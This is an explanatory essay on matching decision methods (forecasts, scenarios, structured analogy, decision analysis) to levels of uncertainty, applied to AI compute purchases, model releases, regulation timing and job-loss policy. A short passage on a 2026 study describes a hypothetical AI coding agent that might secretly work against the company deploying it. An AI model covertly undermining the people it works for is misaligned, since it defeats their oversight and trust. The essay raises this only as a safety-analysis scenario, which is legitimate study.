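# Choosing between forecasts, scenarios and analogies for AI decisions when the future is hard to predict

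## What is low predictability, and what methods exist for deciding under it?

Predictability is how far people can know the outcome of a question in advance, given their evidence and methods. It ranges from the minute of sunrise in Athens on a date several years away, which an astronomer can calculate, to a share price next month, which nobody can predict with similar precision. Questions about artificial intelligence (AI) fall throughout this range. Next year's computing power is fairly predictable because companies order chips and start building data centres well before they switch them on. AI's effects on society over a generation are barely predictable.

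People who make AI policy or run AI companies have to act on both sorts of question. They can draw on a large literature on how to decide when prediction is poor, much of it older than modern AI and concerned with factories, stock markets, reservoirs and hospitals. It offers several methods, but a method that works well on one question can mislead badly on another.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

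Most discussions start from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group. A gambler can work out the chance of throwing a six by reasoning alone. A fire insurer cannot do that for a building, but can count how many similar buildings burned in past years. Knight's manufacturer, deciding whether to enlarge his works, can do neither because there are too few comparable expansions. He estimates how the venture will turn out, and then estimates how far to trust that first estimate.

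Knight qualified his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty in two ways that later users often omit. He thought the difference was one of degree, since anyone can form a class of cases by accepting a loose enough resemblance. He also thought that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a decision considered on its own, because the person turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on it.

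People have long disputed whether odds on a unique event mean anything. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) lists Mill and Keynes among the sceptics who doubted that such an event can have a probability, and contrasts their view with Bayesian techniques that let people state a degree of belief in an event such as Greece leaving the eurozone. The practical way round the dispute is to assess a person's judgements as a group instead of grouping similar events. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about seventy of them should happen. The match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. Knight had seen that judgements could be grouped this way, but he expected it to work only within narrow limits.

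Deep uncertainty is a wider idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND of policies whose effects last for decades, used the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the causal model, meaning the account of which factors, in which combination, produce success or failure;
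- the probabilities to put on the main unknowns;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

RAND still uses this definition, almost word for word, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an overview of its current methods. The definition is broader than Knight's because it includes disagreement as well as ignorance. If two ministries are each sure what AI will do to employment but expect opposite effects, the government they serve is deeply uncertain. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty, the usual practice of predicting first and then acting on the prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. RAND is not a neutral judge, since it has spent more than two decades developing an alternative, but the concern could be valid even if RAND's alternative is not the right one.

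### The case that Makridakis and Taleb made

In 2009 the *International Journal of Forecasting* published a special section on decisions under low predictability. Its editors were Spyros Makridakis, who had helped run large competitions between forecasting methods, and Nassim Taleb, whose book *The Black Swan* is about rare events with very large effects. The eleven papers covered subjects including complex systems, econometrics, medical prognosis, diagnosis by family doctors, business, climate and scenario planning. One reported that only 10% of consultations in primary care end in a confirmed diagnosis. In the opening paper, *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Makridakis and Taleb (2009) claimed that predictability is low in "practically all important areas of our lives".

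The forecasting competitions tested the accuracy of different methods on 4,004 data series, most of them economic, financial or from business. The crudest method, which repeats the latest value, had an average error of 17.9% over horizons of one to eighteen periods. The best method in the comparison, which projects the recent trend but gradually flattens it further into the future, had an average error of 13.6%. The statistically sophisticated Box–Jenkins method did slightly worse, at 14.2%. For every method, the error roughly doubled between one period ahead and eighteen.

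Human judgement did no better. A review of 136 studies comparing clinicians with mechanical rules found that the rules generally did better or about as well, with no systematic exceptions. Makridakis and Taleb pointed out that a star investor's record could be luck. If 8,192 funds each had an even chance of beating the market every year, luck alone could produce one that beat it thirteen years running.

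The editors also claim that often nobody can say how large a forecast's error is likely to be. This claim is more radical than their other one, and it matters more for anyone choosing a method. In games of chance, the likely error can be calculated. The best forecast for ten coin flips is five heads, the chance of exactly five is 0.246, and the chance of every other result follows from the same arithmetic. A stock market provides no such basis for calculation. Between 1900 and 2007, the Dow Jones index moved by more than four standard deviations on 184 days, when a normal curve (the bell shape behind most textbook margins of error) implies practically none. The largest move was 21.2 standard deviations.

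Measuring the spread from past data does not solve the problem, because the spread changes. The standard deviation of daily moves was 1.85% in the 1930s and 0.65% in the 1960s. Kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from extreme days, was 1.89 in the 1970s and 68.84 in the 1980s. An analyst at the end of 1979 who estimated the odds of a crash from the previous ten years would have been badly wrong, despite having plenty of data.

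Makridakis and Taleb gave several reasons why low predictability is normal outside casinos and physics. Errors cluster, so one large error makes another more likely. Events that nobody considered can dominate the total. Probability cannot be observed, so an analyst has to pick a probability model without being able to check that it is right. Most real series are also far shorter than the Dow's, too short to show what their extremes look like.

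The evidence strongly supports the claim that forecasts of economic and financial series have large errors and unreliable margins of error, but it does not show that this holds in "practically all important areas". By the editors' own figures, the best method's error was about a quarter lower than the crudest method's, mostly because it allowed for the seasons and smoothed out noise, and many companies would pay well for that improvement. Their data also include more predictable series, such as weather. In Amsterdam it rains on about half of all days, yet the prediction that tomorrow will be like today is right 69% of the time, and forecasters can reliably estimate how often it will fail. The spread of daily temperature changes in Paris stayed much the same for a century. The weakest paper in the collection proposed a no-change forecast for global temperature and checked it against a small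 sample of errors from 1992 to 2008, but the warming has continued since.

The special section left decision-makers with a dilemma, according to *Forecasting and uncertainty in the economic and business world* (Makridakis, Hogarth and Gaba, 2009). Someone who accepts the limits of forecasting can no longer tell whether a decision is correct, while someone who denies them has an illusion of control and gets unpleasant surprises. The editors advised decision-makers to consider how large the errors could be and how much damage they would do, and to arrange their affairs to survive them. Their closing paper, *Living in a world of low levels of predictability* (2009), offers further proposals.

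### Four methods

**Forecasting** starts from a question precise enough for someone to settle later, and from the past data and expert judgement that bear on it. The forecaster gives a probability, or a distribution over the possible values of a quantity, which is later scored against the outcome. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) draws on tournaments in which five university teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on political and economic questions.

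**Decision analysis** needs more. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, sets out the standard form as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a way the world might turn out, and each cell holds the consequence of choosing that option in that world. The analyst puts a probability $p_j$ on each column $j$ and a value $u$ on each consequence $c_{a,j}$, then computes for every option $a$

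$$EU(a) = \sum_j p_j \, u(c_{a,j})$$

and recommends the option with the highest total. So the method returns a ranking of options. It also presupposes that somebody has already thought of every option worth considering and every contingency that matters, which Helgeson regards as a large part of the work.

**Scenario planning** does not use probabilities. Planners start from the forces that could shape the future and the options available, and develop several distinct, internally consistent futures. They then test each option against each future to see where it would do well and where it would fail. Sometimes this reveals a robust option, one that does acceptably in every future though it may not be the best in any. Lempert and colleagues object that any small number of stories about the long term is bound to be wrong. In their method, computers generate hundreds to millions of scenarios,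 and people search these for robust options.

In **structured analogy**, the analyst collects several past cases, rates each for its similarity to the new one, and weighs them by a rule stated in advance. The result is a judgement about the new case, based for instance on how often comparable attempts succeeded. In everyday analogy, people usually rely on one memorable precedent instead. Knight held that all reasoning about the future ultimately rests on analogy, so the useful choice is how carefully to do it.

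Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke propose choosing among methods like these based largely on how well the decision-maker understands what produces success and how predictable the outcomes are.

### What people mean by "unpredictable"

A manager who says "we can't predict this" may be talking about the world, the forecasters, or the decision, and the remedy depends on which.

How predictable an event is limits how accurate any forecast of it can be. In the long run, no forecaster will call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, so hiring a better one is a waste of money.

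Forecasters can also be much less accurate than the predictability of their field allows. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by some 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. He found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, a fault in judgement that he thinks can be corrected. By contrast, an official who put 50% on the hardest of those questions and was right half the time would be well calibrated in an unpredictable field. The 2009 evidence in places fails to separate poor judgement from unpredictability. When a simple rule outperforms doctors, it shows that the doctors could have been more accurate, whereas fund managers who do no better than chance may well face a market that nobody can predict.

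It also matters how much the decision depends on the forecast. Helgeson describes a stylised study by Brown and colleagues of the reservoirs that supply greater Boston. Brown and colleagues started with a standard for the system rather than a detailed forecast of the region's climate. The standard was that the system should have at least a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. They then worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the existing reservoirs would fall below it. A line separates these combinations, which are "too dry", from all the others, which are "wet enough".

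To judge whether the existing reservoirs will be enough, the city needs only the chance that the climate will be too dry for them, which requires much less from a climate scientist than a full forecast. However, "too dry" lumps a slight shortfall together with a disastrous one. Still, a decision can be manageable even when forecasting is hopeless. A generally good forecast can also lead to the wrong choice if it has a small error right at the point where the best choice changes.

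### Four decisions about AI

The first example is *how much computing capacity an AI company should buy*, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. The company must commit money well before it knows what customers will want. If it buys too little, it turns customers away and delays its own research, and if it buys too much, it pays for idle machines. The company's problem closely resembles that of Knight's manufacturer, and the decision depends heavily on a forecast because the right amount to buy changes with demand.

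*Whether to release a model* is a different sort of problem. A company that has built a model, meaning a trained AI system, can offer it to everyone, offer it to a limited group or hold it back. The company does not know what users will do with the model or whether its tests missed a dangerous ability, but it may not need to know either in full. If it has already decided how much risk of serious harm it will accept, it needs to know whether the model's risk is above or below that limit, much as Boston needed to know about one line. Setting the limit is harder, because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

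A government has to decide when its AI safety rules should start to apply. It could tie them to a calendar date, to the amount of computing used to train a model, or to an ability that shows up in tests. Rules that apply too early burden companies whose systems pose little danger, while a late start misses the systems the rules were meant for. Setting a fixed date means relying on a forecast of how fast AI will progress, and how risky that is depends partly on how accurate past AI forecasts have been. Tying the rules to a tested ability depends less on forecasting but requires better tests.

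The last decision is *how a government should prepare for job losses*. It can pay for retraining, extend unemployment insurance, change how it taxes work, or wait. Of the four decisions, this one comes closest to deep uncertainty in the full sense. Economists disagree about the causal model, since AI could replace workers in a trade or make them so productive that employers want more of them. Nobody has a well-founded probability for either outcome across a whole economy. People who expected the same losses would still disagree about whether to protect particular jobs, the incomes of those who held them, or the towns that depend on them.

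## How is a method matched to a decision?

Many managers choose a method out of habit and use the tool they know best. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) wrote in *Deciding How to Decide* that most companies rely too heavily on discounted cash flow, an estimate of what a project's future earnings are worth today, even when nobody can predict those earnings. They proposed a decision tree with three questions. Does the manager know what produces success? Can the manager predict the outcome, or at least the range of outcomes? Is the knowledge needed for the decision spread among many people?

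### The decision tree of 2013

The question about success is whether managers have a causal model. They have one if they can confidently state a set of if-then rules, such as "if the new process cuts costs by this much, and the lower price wins us that share of the market, then we should invest". They should also be able to build a financial model and test different assumptions in it. A retailer that has opened shops in one country for years can usually do both. A company developing a new product knows some of what matters, while a company whose industry is collapsing under a rival's new technology may not know how to frame its decision. The authors think executives lack a clear causal model for the vast majority of strategic decisions.

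Five decisions that McDonald's might face illustrate the tree, and in three of them the company knows its causal model. When it chooses a site for another American restaurant, it knows that local demographics, traffic, property prices and competitors matter, and it has data on all of them. It can therefore predict the site's performance closely enough to base the decision on discounted cash flow.

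Deciding whether to launch a new sandwich is harder. McDonald's still understands its costs and customers, but it does not know how many people will buy the sandwich or how many of them would otherwise have bought a burger. Market research can supply a range of demand, perhaps with probabilities. The recommended tools for this situation are decision analysis, Monte Carlo simulation (which draws many random cases from the probabilities to show the spread of results), or a valuation of the option to try the sandwich in a few regions first.

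When McDonald's enters an emerging market for the first time, profit probably depends on the same things as elsewhere. But the company faces unfamiliar competitors and suppliers, and market research will not produce a reliable range of outcomes. The authors recommend scenarios that cover uncertainties such as how readily customers accept the food and how far supply costs could vary. They supplement these with analogies to other fast-food companies' entries into developing countries, or to other consumer goods sold in the same country.

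In the remaining two examples, McDonald's does not know what produces success. If it started selling advice on kitchen processes to other food businesses, it could still find out the range of likely results, because companies guard their results less closely than the workings of their business models. If it had to respond to public anger about obesity, it could not foresee the lawsuits, medical findings or new laws that would decide how well its response worked. The recommended method for both is "case-based decision analysis", a structured form of analogy. For obesity, the suggested cases are attempts by tobacco, gambling, firearms and soft-drink companies to present themselves as safer or to influence legislation.

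A manager without a causal model ends up using analogies, whether or not anyone can give a range of outcomes. The reasoning is that the results of similar ventures reflect causes that nobody has identified. But judging similarity requires some idea of what matters, and the argument leaves this difficulty unresolved. If McDonald's does not know what will decide its future, it will struggle to tell whether tobacco or soft drinks is the closer case.

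Whether a company can give a range of outcomes affects how it can collect knowledge from many people. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so somebody has to define the possible events beforehand. Markets can also leak information that a company wants to keep private. A company can instead use the Delphi method, which pools experts' estimates and then consults the experts again. It can also reward whoever comes closest to the true figure, or ask people to rate how similar the new case is to old ones. In this framework, the question of who holds the knowledge is largely separate from the other two, and a company may have to pool knowledge in any of the five situations.

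### Levels of uncertainty

Courtney had published a different scheme in 1997 with Kirkland and Viguerie, colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey. *Strategy Under Uncertainty* sorts decisions by how much remains unknown after the best possible analysis. The scheme has no separate question about the causal model.

Their level 1 is a future clear enough to point to one strategy. An airline facing a new low-cost competitor can find out the competitor's costs and capacity and what each group of passengers wants. Some doubt remains, but not enough to change what the airline should do. A quite vague forecast can therefore belong at level 1 if every plausible value leads to the same choice.

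At level 2, the future will be one of a few separate outcomes. In late 1995, for example, American long-distance telephone companies did not know whether Congress would open the local market to them. "Strategy Under Uncertainty" recommends decision analysis, option valuation and game theory for this level. At level 3, the future lies somewhere in a range with no natural divisions. A European company thinking of selling in India might learn only that between 10% and 30% of customers would buy. The paper recommends at most four or five scenarios, which should together cover the probable range but need not cover everything possible. According to the paper, nobody can calculate an expected value at this level, because the scenarios and their probabilities can't all be listed.

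Level 4 is true ambiguity, such as companies faced when considering large investments in Russia in 1992. They did not know what property law would look like, whether suppliers would survive or what people would buy. Courtney and his co-authors again recommend analogies, and also working backwards from an investment to what one would have to believe for it to pay. In *A fresh look at strategy under uncertainty*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview after the 2008 financial crisis, Courtney gave the example of a $10 million laboratory for an untried therapy. Nobody can estimate its return, but an analyst can work out what it would take to earn 15% (the chance of finding a treatment, the time to market, the price and the years of patent protection) and compare that with the history of drug development. The comparison might show that the project would have to be the most successful drug launch ever,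 or that it would only have to match the median.

The level of uncertainty depends on who is deciding, even when the subject is the same. When FedEx began overnight deliveries, it faced a wide range of possible demand, which is level 3. Its established rival UPS faced two possible outcomes, which is level 2. If the service succeeded, UPS would have to copy it, and if it failed, UPS could leave it alone. Similarly, a company that has just trained an AI model and a regulator reading about it can be at different levels.

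Researchers on deep uncertainty adapted these levels for public policy. In the opening chapter of a book on such decisions, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) apply them to four parts of a problem: the outside world, the model of how the system works, the outcomes, and the weights people give those outcomes. A ministry might have good forecasts of the outside world but no agreement on the weights. At level 1, analysts use one model and test how small changes to its inputs affect the results. At level 2, they have probabilities. At level 3, they have a few plausible futures without probabilities and look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them. At level 4a, they have many plausible futures and rival models, and at level 4b they know only that the future is unknown.

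The numbering of levels varies even within this field. *Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, has five levels, and its level 3 covers futures that people can rank from more to less likely without giving probabilities. People therefore can't tell which method to use for "level 4" unless they know whose numbering it comes from.

The table compares the prescriptions for the same state of knowledge.

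| What the decision-maker knows | Tree of 2013 | Levels of 1997 | Levels of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causal model, and one good-enough forecast | Discounted cash flow | Level 1: market research, discounted cash flow | Level 1: one model, with small changes to its inputs |
| The causal model, and a few outcomes with probabilities | Decision analysis, simulation, option valuation | Level 2: decision analysis, option valuation, game theory | Level 2: expected outcomes |
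| The causal model, and a continuous range with probabilities | Decision analysis, simulation, option valuation | Level 3: scenarios | Level 2: expected outcomes |
| The causal model, and a few outcomes without probabilities | Scenarios, with analogies as a supplement | Level 2: find probabilities, then decision analysis | Level 3: scenarios and a robust option |
| A range of outcomes, but no causal model | Structured analogy | Level 2 or 3: decision analysis or scenarios | Level 3 or 4a: scenarios, or many simulated futures |
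| Neither | Structured analogy | Level 4: analogies, working backwards | Level 4b: monitor events and adapt |

The schemes agree when the future is fairly clear and disagree most when uncertainty is intermediate. Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie estimated from experience that at least half of all strategy problems fall into their levels 2 and 3, which cover this middle ground. The schemes differ partly because the 1997 levels separate a range of outcomes from a list of outcomes, while the other two schemes depend more on whether anyone has probabilities.

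The deeper disagreement is over what to do without a causal model. The business authors would collect past cases, while the deep-uncertainty researchers would build several rival models and check whether a policy holds up under each. The better choice depends on whether there is any theory to build the models on. Hydrologists can simulate a reservoir under many climates, but nobody has equations for predicting how the public will feel about hamburgers. A government preparing for job losses from AI is closer to the hydrologists' situation, because economists have competing models of how automation affects employment.

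Simulation also costs money, and Marchau and colleagues expect methods for deep uncertainty to be worth the expense when the uncertainty is deep, there are many policies to choose from, and the system is too complex for experts to judge by intuition which policy leads to which outcome. If experts can judge that, ordinary scenario planning may be enough. Courtney (2003), in *Decision‐driven scenarios for assessing four levels of uncertainty*, added that different scenario techniques suit different levels of uncertainty, so advice to use scenarios is incomplete unless it specifies the technique.

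Sources also disagree about how to handle the deepest uncertainty. AU4DM's *Decision Support Tools for Complex Decisions Under Uncertainty*, a catalogue by a network of researchers and practitioners, sorts tools by how well people understand cause and effect. It says no structured tool can help when events are wholly outside experience, and recommends taking small probing actions and watching what happens until the situation starts to make sense. Courtney would still look for analogies. A decision-maker can do both if probing is easy, but the advice to probe is of little use to someone who can make only one large, irreversible move.

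### A model release, step by step

Suppose an AI company must decide whether to release a newly trained model to everyone. At the top of the tree, the company tries to write its causal model as if-then rules. It can do this reasonably well for revenue, since it knows what the model costs to run and how customers responded to earlier ones. For harm, a rule might read, "If the model fails our tests of dangerous knowledge, and our safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, then the chance of serious harm this year is below our limit." The company can measure the two conditions, but the conclusion also depends on what the tests missed, what determined users will try and how well prepared their targets are, and the company has no sound basis for specifying these.

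The decision therefore splits into two. For revenue, as for the new sandwich, the business is understood, demand falls within a range and earlier sales provide probabilities, so the tree leads to decision analysis. The question of harm follows the tree's other branch.

The company then asks whether it can predict the outcomes. It can list some, such as no notable misuse, a contained incident or a disaster, though it might leave out the one that happens. As with obesity and the consulting business, the answer does not change the prescribed method, which is structured analogy. The company would collect earlier releases of similarly capable models, its own and other companies', along with releases of security tools that both attackers and defenders use, and record what followed each. This method is weak if the company is worried because the model can do something new, since the earlier releases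 lacked that ability.

The company then considers who holds the relevant knowledge. Its own testers know what the model did in trials, outside evaluators may have found other things, and security agencies know what attackers are looking for. A Delphi exercise among people sworn to secrecy would be a safer way to combine this knowledge than a prediction market, whose prices could reveal a dangerous ability before anyone had a defence.

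The company can also decide in stages. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke recommend small experiments when uncertainty is high, and cite colleges that tried out free online courses before committing themselves. The company could similarly release the model to a limited group and watch how they use it. This works only while the company can withdraw access, which it cannot do once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The company also still has to judge how much risk of harm is acceptable in return for the revenue, because the decision tree does not cover that question.

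### Overrating what one knows

People have to place their own decision in the tree, and they tend to overrate their knowledge, as the NATO officials in Friedman's study did. This mistake is hard to notice, because a manager who wrongly believes that she has a causal model and sound probabilities will choose decision analysis, get a precise answer and see no reason to look further.

In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Courtney admitted that he was too confident from day to day in his own ability to predict. He also expected that most companies' planners would find, in hindsight, that they had treated many level 3 and 4 problems as if they were at levels 1 and 2. In 1997 he and his co-authors had called level 4 rare, but after the crisis he put most important decisions at levels 3 and 4. He said that perhaps the world had not changed much, only people's perception of it. The two statements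 cover somewhat different sets of decisions, but they suggest that the levels were hard to apply even for Courtney, who helped devise them.

Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie found that managers tend to see the world as either predictable or completely unpredictable. Those who see it as unpredictable abandon analysis and follow their instincts, or put off strategic decisions and focus on cutting costs. This is a mistake, because even in very uncertain markets, managers usually know something important.

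Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke's remedy is for managers to choose their method openly, in front of colleagues who put questions to them:

- Someone sure of the causal model has to say whether the link between the success factors and the results might have changed since the company built its models.
- Someone sure of the outcomes and their probabilities has to explain why other plausible outcomes are impossible, and what assumptions the probabilities rest on.
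- Someone sure that the company already has the knowledge it needs has to say who would be on a dream team of advisers, and why.

The authors report from their consulting work that people who face these questions are less likely to think a decision straightforward and more likely to use scenarios and analogies. This is plausible, but colleagues who share a blind spot will not ask about it, and people sometimes misjudge a decision because it suits them. At one technology company they advised, the forecasting group used the same tool for every product, whatever its stage of life. Business unit heads wanted simple forecasts. They also paid nothing for the capital used for research and development, so they pressed the forecasters to raise their revenue estimates. The authors would have had the forecasters report to the finance chief instead. By the same logic, the team that wants to launch an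 AI model should not decide how well the company understands it.

*Levels of Uncertainty* (2021), a post on a quality management blog, recommends that when people disagree about how uncertain a situation is, they assume the deepest level of uncertainty anyone proposes until evidence persuades that person otherwise. This guards against overconfidence, but it also lets one anxious colleague turn a routine decision into months of scenario work. The rule makes most sense when a mistake would be disastrous or irreversible.

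In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever decides on an AI release should sign a statement that their understanding is sufficient. The proposal builds on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, which is in effect a written causal model. Barrett and colleagues worry that a safety case no longer shows that anybody understands the system, because companies work under time pressure and AI can now write documents that look coherent. To support the statement, the decision-maker would show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and would list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

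Barrett and colleagues tried this on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products and must consider whether the agent might secretly work against it. Writing out what the decision-maker needed to understand led them to change the safety argument, the system and the decision itself. They designed tests of understanding but did not give them to anyone, so it is still unknown whether an overconfident executive would fail them.

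### Does anyone need to switch methods?

A Bayesian can object to the whole scheme by arguing that people always have some degree of belief about what will happen and can state it as a number. Once every outcome has a probability, the expected-value sum works for both the restaurant site and the obesity crisis. On this view, knowing less should make the probabilities more spread out, but it is no reason to change method. In describing Bayesian methods, AU4DM's contributors write that probabilities can in practice model most uncertainties about the external world and "arguably all of them conceptually".

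Bayesians can add that methods without probabilities often contain them in disguise. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise this worry about robustness: to measure how robust an option is, an analyst seems to need a measure over possible futures that behaves just like a probability. They think the worry may be answerable. It clearly applies to some practical advice, though. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for American transport officials, tells readers to score each option in every scenario and to treat the highest average as the most robust. If option $a$ scores $s_{a,j}$ in scenario $j$ and there are $n$ scenarios, that average is

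$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{a,j}$$

which is the expected-value formula with a probability of $1/n$ on every scenario. Suppose a bold plan scores 9 in a boom and 2 in a slump, while a cautious plan scores 5 in both. The bold plan wins by 5.5 to 5. If the planners now write a second slump scenario with the same scores, the bold plan falls to 4.3 and the cautious one wins. Nobody has learned anything about the economy. The planners have simply raised the probability of a slump from a half to two thirds without noticing.

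Helgeson argues that methods for deep uncertainty mostly help people build the table that the expected-value formula starts from, often by adding options after a first analysis has exposed a weakness. Many of these methods contain no rule for making the final choice, so on this view a Bayesian can use them and then calculate an expected value as before.

Analysts can also bring in probabilities at the end. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study by Robalino and Lempert that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and both together. The researchers simulated the policies across combinations of assumptions drawn from a set of 1,611, without first settling how likely severe climate damage was. They recorded each policy's regret, the gap between its result and the best available result in that future, and then mapped which policy was best under which probabilities. The combined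 policy was best if both high damage from climate change and an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale were at least moderately likely. Officials who could never agree on exact probabilities might agree that both were at least moderately likely, which would be enough to choose the combined policy.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, reject the Bayesian standard itself. They argue that when nobody can meaningfully specify probabilities, people who try to maximise expected value may be deceiving themselves. In their view, people should instead decide what result would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad's worry applies most strongly to this reply, because someone has to say what makes one set of circumstances wider than another.

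*New paper out on decision making* (2021), a post on a Lund University research blog, describes a compromise called robust Bayesian analysis. Analysts set upper and lower bounds on the probabilities, and on the values if people disagree about those, and see which options remain. AU4DM's contributors are wary of methods that use ranges instead of single numbers, because many such methods break basic principles of rationality.

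Bayesians are right that people can still use probabilities when they run out of data. A Bayesian would also look to past cases for those probabilities, so analogy and decision analysis can be used together. But Bayesian theory is about how one person can be consistent, so a government whose ministries disagree needs another way to decide whose probabilities to use.

### The evidence for matching

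*Deciding How to Decide* promises that with the right tool, the odds of a good decision "go way up". Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke cite no test of this. They cite a study in which two of them forecast the box-office revenue of 19 films by analogy, but it compares one method with others and doesn't test a rule for choosing between them. A proper test would give similar decisions to two groups of managers, one with the tree and one without, and compare the results. This would be hard to do because large strategic decisions are rare, take years to play out and depend partly on luck.

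There is even less evidence for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers decision trees, methods for weighing several criteria, and RAND's approach of testing options across many simulated futures. It concludes that their suitability for the most advanced AI systems "remains largely untested". It is more critical of cost-benefit analysis, which works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can price the harms, although Meta and Anthropic both refer to weighing benefits against risks in their safety frameworks. A company that uses the tree today is relying on its logic and on consultants' experience. The challenge questions are the safest part to adopt, since they take an afternoon and remain useful even if the tree's recommendations are wrong.

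## Is the question about a range or about separate outcomes?

Managers can sometimes list the possible outcomes of a decision, as with a lawsuit that the company will win, lose or settle. In other cases they know only roughly where a number will fall, as with next year's sales. With a list, they can draw a tree that has a branch for each outcome, with a probability and a payoff for each branch. A range contains too many values for that, so they need a distribution (a curve that shows how likely the number is to fall in any given interval) or at least a few representative values.

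In 1997, Courtney and colleagues used this question to separate their levels 2 and 3. Their examples of separate outcomes include paper and chemical companies waiting to see whether a rival will build a new plant. Economies of scale make small plants uncompetitive, so the rival will add a lot of capacity or none. Their examples of a range include electronic payment, where products could fall anywhere between purely paper and purely electronic.

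Later descriptions differ on whether the range has bounds. *Four levels of uncertainty* (Millett, 2002), a review of Courtney's 2001 book *20/20 Foresight*, places it between two expected extremes. *Quick takes* (2003), a journal's summary of its own articles, calls the range in Courtney's 2003 article "unbounded". This is probably a mistake, because Courtney told McKinsey Quarterly in 2008 that analysts can put bounds on the outcomes at every level except the fourth. The difference matters because a planner can prepare for the worst value in a bounded range, but there is no latest possible date for the arrival of a new technology.

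Despite the 1997 article's claim about expected values, a continuous scale does not in itself prevent anyone from calculating one. If $f(x)$ is the probability density of a quantity $x$, and $c_a(x)$ is the consequence of option $a$ when that quantity turns out to be $x$, the sum used for a list becomes an integral:

$$EU(a) = \int u(c_a(x))\, f(x)\, dx$$

Often nobody can defend a particular $f$. By 2013, Courtney and colleagues were willing to put demand for the new sandwich on an outcome tree, even though that demand is just as continuous.

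Such a tree replaces the range with a few points, which works well for some purposes and badly for others. Suppose a company entering India thinks every market share between 10% and 30% is equally likely. It divides the range into three equal slices and assigns a third of the probability to each midpoint, about 13%, 20% and 27%. The average is still 20%. But if the venture makes money only above 15%, the chance of success is two in three using the three points and three in four using the full distribution. For planners without probabilities, the 1997 advice is to look beyond the two extremes, which are easy to describe but seldom help with the decision, and to drop any scenario that has no implications of its own.

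### Four tests

A question is about a range if values between two possible outcomes can also occur. Market share is a range because it can be 20% as well as 10% or 30%. Economic growth is too, although labels like "boom" and "slump" can make it sound like a set of separate outcomes. Whether to build a large plant is a question about separate outcomes, because there is little between building it and not building it.

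*Does the outcome depend on something that could go one way or the other?* This could be a vote, a court ruling, a rival's investment decision or a contest between standards. In the mid-1990s, people did not know whether online commerce would run on proprietary networks, such as Microsoft's, or on open ones like the internet. Courtney and his co-authors put that question at level 2 (separate outcomes) and consumer demand for networked applications at level 3 (a range), though Microsoft had to deal with both in the same decision.

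*Is the list exhaustive and exclusive?* Probabilities on a tree must add up to one, which makes sense only if exactly one of the outcomes will happen. "The law passes" and "the law is delayed" fail this test because a delayed law can still pass. An extra branch for "anything else" completes the list, though its payoff is hard to estimate. Long-term scenarios usually fail the test too. Millett reports that scenario planners in the tradition of the oil company Shell reject probabilities on scenarios, while the research organisation Battelle had used them for over twenty years. He attributes much of the dispute to confusion between judgemental and statistical probabilities. A better argument for the planners' position is that three or four stories about the distant future do not cover every possibility, so their probabilities need not add up to one.

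*Does the payoff jump at a threshold, even though the quantity is continuous?* Demand for FedEx's overnight service could fall anywhere on a range, but UPS mainly needed to know whether it would be high enough to force a response. In such cases the forecaster should estimate the whole range and then work out the probability of passing the threshold.

This last test casts doubt on one of the examples from 1997. Courtney and his co-authors say that electricity companies often face separate outcomes, because either natural gas or oil will be the cheaper fuel. But the payoff does not jump when the two prices are equal. If gas ends up 1% cheaper, the owner of an oil-fired plant loses very little, and if it ends up 60% cheaper, the owner may be ruined. The owner therefore needs a distribution of the price gap, not just the probability that gas will be cheaper.

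### Six questions about AI

| Question | Type | Form of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| When will an automated coder arrive? | Range, plus "never" | A distribution of dates, with some probability kept back for "never" |
| Will a named law pass? | Separate outcomes | A probability for each version of the law and for failure |
| How much computing capacity will there be next year? | Range | A distribution |
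| Will a model cross a danger threshold? | Threshold on a range | A distribution of test scores, then the chance of passing the limit |
| Will AI-driven research become self-sustaining? | Separate regimes | A probability for each regime, with a range inside each |
| What share of jobs will be lost? | Range | A distribution, checked for separate regimes |

An automated coder is an AI system that can do a professional programmer's whole job unaided. When one will arrive is a question about a range, since it could be any date and no vote or ruling will decide which. The date also depends on the definition, because ability grows by degrees and someone has to choose the point at which it counts as the whole job. "Never" is a separate outcome, and a forecaster who leaves it out will either make the average date too early or assign its probability to an arbitrary distant year.

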